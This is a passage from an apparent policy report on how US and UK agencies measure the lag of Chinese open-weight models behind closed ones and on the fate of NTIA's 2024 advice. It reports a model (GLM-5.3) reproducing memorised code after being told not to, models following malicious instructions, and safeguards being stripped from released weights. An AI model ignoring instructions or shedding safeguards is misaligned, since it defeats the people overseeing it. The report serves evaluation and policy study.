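CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted each ability to a score on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

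Finally, CAISI finds an older American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI put it eight months behind.

The choice of tasks can change that answer a great deal. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with American models only two months old. It scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. But on CAISI's private software benchmark, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private questions are useful because a model may have seen public ones in training, but outsiders cannot check whether the private ones are fair. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

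Testers who record only whether a model succeeds may also mistake memorized answers for skill. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### The evaluations so far

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions, such as to send phishing emails. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight,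 so the evaluation compared countries more than it compared open and closed models. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, but in cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A single overall figure for its lag would have hidden the shorter lag in cybersecurity, the more dangerous field.

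UK AISI got similar results with a different method. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like one released five months earlier.

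UK AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack alone. Its simulated company network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. UK AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

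The two agencies then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's stated deadline for releasing the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

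On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark six days earlier, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. The agencies did not estimate how many months behind Kimi K3 was. Its hosting arrangements had limited them to a few tests, and they relied on this one benchmark to estimate its overall cyber ability.

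CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind leading American systems, The Straits Times reported. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and found a longer lag for the same model.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Estimated lag |
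|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields tested | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, via The Straits Times | Cyber | About 4 months |
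| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Do the tests serve trade policy?

Every model in the table comes from a Chinese company, so readers may reasonably ask whether CAISI tests foreign models to help American ones sell. When NIST announced the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also administers export controls and promotes American technology abroad. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI's chart showed China falling further behind, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

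CAISI's methods partly address this. It chose its benchmarks in advance and ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.AI had written. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese companies, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks, the same as CAISI's cyber estimate, but found a longer lag of almost seven months in a simulated attack.

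CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 was more favourable to the Chinese model than Epoch AI's, so it is hard to argue that CAISI always exaggerates American leads. But a short lag can also be used to support a trade policy. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". Supporters of tighter export controls might prefer a short lag, although a company selling American models would prefer a long one.

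Bias is more likely in the choice of which models to test and in how politicians describe the results. The comparisons of safeguards also need care, because CAISI tested American models with the protections their developers add to the public service but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any such additions. The GLM-5.2 results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading the weights, but CAISI acknowledged that they may not reflect Z.AI's own hosted service.

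An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, proposed that the government apply the same testing standards to all models, American or foreign, open or closed. This would make selective testing harder. But one of the faults the article proposed measuring was "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which would count almost entirely against foreign models.

### Can a consultation outlast the policymaking runway?

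NTIA published its report nine months after President Biden's order. All the lags in the table are shorter than that, so a consultation as long as NTIA's can outlast the policymaking runway, the time an open-weight model takes to acquire a leading closed model's capability. Suppose officials start a nine-month consultation when a dangerous capability appears in a closed model. An open-weight model will match that capability five months before they finish if the lag is four months, and one month before they finish if it is eight.

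In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on software from start to finish without help. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times. A nine-month consultation that began with the Mythos announcement would still have been running when the paper appeared.

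Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells access to closed models, so it benefits from warnings about open ones. Irregular's tests also showed a much larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the newest closed models. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. But GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos, so its lead does not show that officials would have had longer to prepare for Mythos-level attacks.

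The comparison matters only if officials wait for the consultation to end before acting. A government that monitors models continuously can test each important one as it appears and use responses it has already agreed on. NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 only 31 days after the model came out, and UK AISI says it will keep testing leading open-weight models. A nine-month consultation could run alongside this work, perhaps to decide which test results should trigger a response.

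Fast testing is not enough, though, if it starts with the open-weight model. By the time CAISI reported on GLM-5.2, anyone could have downloaded it. To use the time before open-weight models catch up, officials have to test the closed models that reach a capability first. The Kimi K3 assessment did come out before the weights, because Moonshot initially offered the model only as a hosted service, but the four days in between were only enough to warn people and far too few to make a rule. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

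How much a delay matters also depends on what prompted the consultation. NTIA had to answer a general question about open weights, and no particular dangerous capability had prompted the order, so its nine months mattered less than they would have in an emergency. A consultation on legal principles or on who should bear the burden of proof can also take longer than the lag, because the answers will still be useful for the next model.

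In other cases, officials may not need to consult. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Governments can encourage this kind of repair work while they decide what to do about model weights.

The lag could also grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips in other Asian countries and American companies are making it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs. Even then, a nine-month consultation would end just as the open-weight model arrived. Officials also cannot assume that past lags will continue. UK AISI cautioned that its July results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview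 and GPT-5.5.

Capabilities can change considerably while officials deliberate. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the length nearly quadruples in nine months, so evidence from the start of a consultation may be badly out of date by the end.

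### How the 2024 risk findings have aged

NTIA's 2024 assessment of cyber risk drew on a British judgement that attackers would still need human expertise to find and exploit software flaws. Kimi K3, a model whose weights are now public, has since carried out all 32 steps of an attack without human help. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

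The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access. Many small organisations have networks like that, so the finding is still serious.

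The best closed models remain more capable than any open-weight one, so these results do not settle how large the marginal risk is. But people can remove the safeguards from released weights, so a criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic would block may get more practical help from a weaker open-weight model. The new tests make a substantial marginal risk more plausible than it was in 2024, but they do not measure it, because nobody in them acts as a criminal choosing between a closed model and an open-weight one.

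The biological evidence is less direct. NTIA stated in 2024 that no available model gave more help with weapons than the internet did. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has since found that AI models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI is also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. NTIA's statement would be very hard to defend for today's models.

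Those findings cover AI in general, and help with ordinary laboratory work differs from help with a weapon. For open-weight models, the closest evidence is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The model scored 91% on a difficult science benchmark, against 96% for GPT-5.5, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure, even though it might not help anyone build a weapon.

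UK AISI also warned against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. Open-weight models may be four months behind in cybersecurity and much more or less in biology. A useful next test would make the comparison NTIA lacked by having non-experts attempt the same harmless laboratory task with an open-weight model, a closed model or only the internet.

### What testing leaves out

None of these evaluations measures a model's benefits. UK AISI lists several benefits of open weights but puts no figures on them. Its cost comparison comes closest to measuring one. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices help both small companies that want to check their own networks and criminals who want to attack them.

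Tests also cannot show what people do with a model once they have it. A high score on a cyber benchmark doesn't show whether criminals have adopted the model or still use older tools that work well enough. The people who see actual use are often outside government. NTIA received Thorn's evidence about the extortion of children and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's point about academic laboratories through comments, and could not have learned either by testing the models alone.

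Even perfect measurements would leave some questions unanswered. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing a race influences decisions more than benchmarks do. Similarly, testers can report a four-month lag for open-weight models, but not whether that is long enough to prepare or how much research a country should give up to lengthen it. Officials need to hear from the people each choice would hurt.

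Testers can also use comments to decide what to test. NTIA's strongest evidence of harm concerned image generators, but none of the 2026 evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI described above tested one.

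## How did the report reach decision-makers, and what became of its advice?

NTIA's report went to President Biden in July 2024 as non-binding advice. Its clearest effect on binding law came in January 2025, when another part of the Commerce Department cited it while exempting open weights from new export controls. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report, and his administration never enforced the export rule.

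### From agency staff to the president

NTIA's staff wrote the report on behalf of the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo. She had to consult the State Department and the heads of other relevant agencies before advising the president, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). Those agencies could object to a recommendation, but the order did not give them the power to veto it.

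Raimondo endorsed the report in NTIA's press release, calling it "a roadmap for responsible AI innovation". Her view mattered because she also oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that controls exports of sensitive technology.

The order's section on open weights required no further action after the president received the report. It set no deadline for Biden to accept or reject the recommendations and did not require agencies to explain why they had not followed them. NTIA has no power to regulate AI developers, so companies had no legal obligation to follow the report.

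BIS does have such power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require export licences and investigate violations, including criminal ones. Export law was one of the few tools the government already had for making NTIA's advice binding.

### The January 2025 export rule

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule expanded controls on advanced chips and created a new control on model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally refuse one for most destinations. Companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt if they met security conditions.

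The rule exempted open weights from licensing, and BIS cited NTIA's report twice when it explained why. It first cited the report when it called the exemption "consistent with its general practice". It did so again when it repeated NTIA's central advice, promising that the government would keep monitoring open-weight models and consider what to do if the risks grew.

BIS also gave its own reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It made points similar to NTIA's about research and small firms, and cited translation apps as an example of what small firms had built.

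BIS determined that "for now" the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks, a question NTIA had left open. BIS gave no measurement of the benefits or the risks that would explain why its conclusion was firmer than NTIA's.

Another part of the rule resembles NTIA's reasoning without crediting it. BIS exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. The US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to decide which open-weight model was the most powerful. NTIA had used the same logic when it compared new releases with weights that were already public. Under the BIS rule, each more capable open release would have exempted more closed models, and a release that matched the best closed model would have exempted almost all of them.

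BIS departed from NTIA's advice on how to identify dangerous models. NTIA's *Recommendations* had accepted training-computation figures only as a first step in deciding which models deserved attention. BIS based the control on training computation, which it called a reasonable proxy for performance, although it said it would consider better measures.

BIS was legally allowed to issue the rule without asking the public first, and it invited comments only after publication. NTIA's consultation was therefore the nearest thing to an advance public hearing on the exemption. But BIS said it had prepared the rule over a year with experts from the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, and did not mention the consultation. Unlike NTIA's request for comments, BIS's let companies submit confidential evidence if they also filed a public version.

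### The fight over California's SB 1047

The report was used earlier in state politics. In August 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most advanced AI models from causing severe harm. The bill did not single out open models, but *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, said the bill could significantly affect the release of weights.

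On 7 August, eight days after NTIA's report came out, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. She accepted that the dangers might justify this, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise" and cited NTIA's report in support.

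Lofgren described NTIA's recommendation fairly, including the call for monitoring. But she treated NTIA's lack of evidence for restrictions as evidence against them.

Lofgren could make her case without the report. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats in the House, made many of the same arguments to the speaker of the State Assembly without citing NTIA. They added that California could not stop someone from releasing an altered model in another state, and that controls on physical tools would do more to prevent weapons attacks. The congressional testimony they cited was from October 2023, before NTIA published its questions. Lofgren's first letter shows that the report reached a senior member of Congress, but not that witnesses used it at hearings.

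The consultation also supplied material for lobbying. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted its own comments to NTIA in *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, which warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill would harm small firms that use open-source models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and Lofgren praised the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her statement listed two letters from members of Congress, but not the one that had cited NTIA.

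It is hard to credit any single argument with the veto. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Mozilla and eight of the state's House Democrats among the bill's opponents. The eight Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* said of their letter that "it worked". But Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied against the bill. The order of events cannot show which opponents persuaded Newsom, let alone whether NTIA's report did.

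### After the revocation

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 174 days after NTIA published its report. In a further order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he told senior White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the rescinded order.

NTIA had already delivered the report, but the revocation removed much of what its advice relied on, including the order's requirement that companies report their safety tests. NTIA had also wanted the government to keep hiring specialists through the AI Talent Surge, a recruitment drive the same order had launched.

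The two parts of the advice therefore fared differently. By doing nothing, the new administration followed the advice to leave open weights unrestricted, but monitoring required staff, money and instructions.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the export rule's requirements would have applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said it would repeal the rule, but the formal process was slow. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that the department withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026.

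Two months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) answered a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the May 2025 announcement. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the export rule legally remained in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.

BIS planned to complete its repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The repeal apparently came in November. Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reported a formal repeal and an exemption for American companies in five countries. That exemption matches a chip rule that took effect on 19 November and, according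 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restored earlier licence requirements. BIS's own announcement (2026) discussed remote access to chips but did not mention the repeal.

Little changed for developers of open-weight models, because the rule had exempted them and they could still publish without it. But the basis for monitoring weakened. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department no longer had a regulatory reason to identify the most capable open-weight model, and BIS's promise to keep watching the risks was part of the rule that its own department had rejected.

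### What happened to each recommendation

Officials sometimes did what NTIA had recommended, but for other reasons. Good evidence of the report's influence would be an official who cited it as a reason for a decision, or a plan that changed after the report was published.

Several actions in 2026 fit the advice but do not meet that standard. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that work on voluntary testing sped up after Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described classified benchmarks for deciding which models the programme covers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) described an export directive against two closed Anthropic models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective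 bans over blanket restrictions* reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese open models to a general ban.

| Recommendation | What was done, by whom and when | Did the report cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and disclosure | The AI Safety Institute already planned to test leading models in July 2024. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to submit their strongest models up to 30 days before release (NHPR). In August the White House said the tests would not cover open-weight models (The Straits Times). | Not shown. The institute's plans came first, and Mythos Preview gave the later effort its urgency. |
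| Research | The Energy Department was planning research on dual-use models, and the Copyright Office was studying AI and copyright, by July 2024 (NTIA). | No. NTIA cited both as existing work. |
| Indicators and thresholds | BIS set a threshold for closed weights in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order called for classified cyber benchmarks (JURIST). Neither set a threshold for restricting open weights. | Not shown. BIS used the 10²⁶ figure from the 2023 order. |
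| Tracking the gap between open and closed models | BIS gave the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department the task of identifying the strongest open-weight model in January 2025. CAISI published estimates of the gap in 2026. | Possible for BIS, which cited the report elsewhere in the rule. Not shown for CAISI. |
| Federal expertise | Biden's recruitment drive began under the 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order gave the federal personnel office 60 days to act on hiring cybersecurity specialists (Congressional Research Service). | No for the first, which predates the report. Not shown for the second. |
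| Readiness to restrict | BIS promised continued monitoring in January 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required export licences for two closed models (Khawam). In July the White House was considering bans on some open ones (The Decoder). | Partly for BIS, which cited the report for its promise. Not shown for the 2026 actions. |

The best evidence of the report's influence comes from a single rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned before companies had to comply with most of it. Another government also did part of the monitoring. Hedlin (2026) urged Washington to develop safer open-weight models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but the estimate of the gap came from UK AISI.

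### Did the report settle policy, or match it?

The sequence of events is some evidence that the report settled American policy in favour of openness. In 2023 the government had no agreed position on open weights. After NTIA's report, the Commerce Department exempted them from its export rule and cited the report. Trump then discarded both Biden's order and the rule, but developers could still publish their weights.

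But officials would probably have exempted open weights anyway. BIS called the exemption its general practice, and the rule relied on a definition of "published" material that was already in the export regulations. NTIA wrote that its approach followed "longstanding U.S. government policies" in favour of wide access to digital technologies.

The law also weighed against a restriction. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the First Amendment's protection of computer code constrained BIS. The essay treats the legal question as more settled than NTIA did, and BIS did not include free speech among its stated reasons. Even so, the prospect of a court challenge would have made a restriction less attractive.

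The change of president is further evidence that NTIA's report did not have a large effect. Trump's running mate had supported open-source AI before the election, so the new administration had its own reasons to leave weights unrestricted. It is unlikely to have kept this one part of Biden's AI policy because NTIA had recommended it.

BIS had said that its judgement held only "for now". The Straits Times reported that by August 2026 some officials had considered restricting open-weight models.

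The report may still have made a difference inside the Commerce Department. BIS was creating a new control on model weights and had to decide which models it would cover. NTIA's recent public report, based on hundreds of comments, supported limiting the control to closed models. If BIS's drafts from before July 2024 did not already exempt open weights, NTIA's advice may have changed the rule; otherwise, the report gave BIS little more than a source to cite.

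## How has Washington gathered evidence on open-weight models since then?

Since 2024, Washington has gathered evidence on open-weight models through a broad public request, a call for scientific contributions, a congressional investigation, an unpublished testing scheme and lobbying. Officials did not use any of these to ask the public NTIA's central question, which was whether developers should be free to publish the weights of very capable models. They mostly assumed that American open-weight models were good for the country, and either looked for ways to get more of them or studied the dangers of Chinese models.

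| Route | Who took part | What became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request on an AI Action Plan, February 2025 | Anyone who wished to write | 10,068 comments and the final plan | The White House left release decisions to developers |
| Energy Department call, August 2026 | Organisations and researchers with models, data or technical skills | The terms of the call | Work on an open scientific model |
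| House investigation, April to November 2026 | Three companies, plus agencies, industry and academics in private | A report of about 50 pages, without its classified annex | 12 recommendations, which bind nobody |
| Voluntary testing framework, August 2026 | No public list | Press reports | Tests that reportedly leave out open-weight models |
| Open letter, July 2026 | More than 70 companies | The letter and its signatories | No decision clearly due to the letter |

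### The AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump told his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas for the plan, and it accepted comments until 15 March. The comment period was a week longer than NTIA's, and OSTP received about 30 times as many comments.

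The larger number is weak evidence about open weights. NTIA had asked detailed questions about them, whereas OSTP asked for the most important policy actions on AI in general and listed some 20 possible subjects, including open-source development, chips, energy, intellectual property and export controls. Commenters could support open models in a sentence without saying what risks those models add or what they were comparing them with.

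The comments showed what some large developers wanted. OpenAI suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that endanger privacy or security. Anthropic asked the government to improve its ability to test models for national security risks. Anyone could read these requests and compare them with the companies' products.

The comments' effect is harder to trace. OSTP told commenters that officials might reuse their text without attribution, and the plan credits none of them for its passage on open models. NTIA, by contrast, had cited dozens of submissions in its endnotes.

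The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its section on open-source and open-weight models gives four reasons to support them. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and organisations can use them with data they cannot send to that provider. Academic researchers need weights for rigorous experiments. The models also have geopolitical value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

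The plan says that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and told NTIA to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had been unable to say whether the benefits of open weights exceeded the risks.

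The plan's section on open models mentioned no risks of releasing weights. Elsewhere, the plan told CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. As a result, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. These evaluations kept part of the monitoring that NTIA had recommended, but the plan did not connect their results to any decision about releases.

### The Energy Department's call for contributions

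In August 2026 the Energy Department asked for help building open-weight models for science as part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up research. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) described three ways to take part. Organisations could offer their own open-weight models if they documented how they had developed the training data and evaluation methods. Researchers could supply scientific data or benchmarks. Teams could adapt the department's models for particular jobs, such as assisting in a laboratory or replacing a slow simulation.

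This request was much narrower than NTIA's, and the answers are easier to check. If someone claims that a dataset will improve a model of new materials, the department can train the model on it and measure the result. The documentation requirement also covers more than weights.

The department had already decided to build the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American company that makes open-weight models and sells access to its models through an API. The first deadline, for contributions to the model's initial training, was one week after the department announced the call, so only people with material ready could meet it. The department planned further rounds about every three months, so people who missed the first would have later chances to contribute.

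Biology is one of the fields the department hopes to serve. NTIA had singled out biological design tools, even small ones, as a possible danger. A call for contributions is a poor way to learn whether some of the data should stay out of a public model, because it attracts people with something to add and offers no obvious way to take part for someone who thinks a dataset is too dangerous to include.

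### The House investigation

Two House committees sought evidence by writing directly to companies, a method that can reach internal records. In April 2026 their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to Jones (2026), they asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them, and what they had discussed with the models' developers. They also asked the employees involved to attend an in-person briefing. The delivery company DoorDash received a similar letter in July.

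The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. For it, they reviewed company documents, written answers and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry representatives and academics. They also drew on published research, including a September advisory from three federal security agencies. The foreword names the three companies but describes the roundtable participants only by category.

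The committees' most useful evidence is on why companies choose Chinese models. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to Uren (2026), who analysed the report for the national security publication Lawfare. Airbnb, which uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, said proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". When companies buy access through an API, American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. Uren noted that the committees did not evaluate what it costs companies to run the weights themselves, so the saving for those companies remains unknown.

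Three companies known to use Chinese models are too few to show how common the practice is, so the committees used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of the text that its American customers sent or received went through open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could badly understate the use of Chinese models because it omits companies that run them privately. But the data could also overstate their use, because OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models, and its figures omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

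Anysphere's own product shows why use is hard to track. In March 2026 the company released a coding model called Composer 2, and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. Until then, Cursor's customers could use a Chinese model without knowing it. The committees recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, which would help buyers identify such models.

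The argument that these models endanger the companies using them is weaker. In April, Moolenaar told Semafor that they "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". By November the committees had reached a more cautious finding, that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might not detect. Uren called this part "a bit handwavy" and pointed out that any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treated its models' output as untrusted and used several overlapping safeguards, which are sensible precautions with a model from any country.

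The investigation announced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) also grouped open-weight Chinese systems with those that companies reach through an API. Only companies that use an API have to send their data to the Chinese developer. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. Her argument applies to data leaving the company, but not to flaws hidden in the weights or to criminals who download the same model.

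As evidence of the danger from criminals, the committees cited Anthropic's September warning about Z.AI's newest model, but the foreword attributes it only to "an American frontier AI developer". The committees should have named Anthropic, because it competes with Z.AI. They also cited breaches at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence of real misuse, but they don't show that the attacker would have failed with another model.

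The foreword compares Chinese AI with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argued that AI models will be harder to remove because people adapt and rename them. They also warned of dependence, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. But a company that has downloaded weights can keep running them if Beijing cuts off later versions, so it would fall behind gradually, which is less serious than losing a service overnight.

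The chairmen had reached part of their conclusion before they finished collecting evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter to DoorDash, in which they wrote that an effective federal approach should scrutinise reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. They added that the investigation would establish the facts to inform that approach. The November recommendations follow the same outline.

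The committees made 12 proposals. These include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and bans on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on the models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in an order made public in October.

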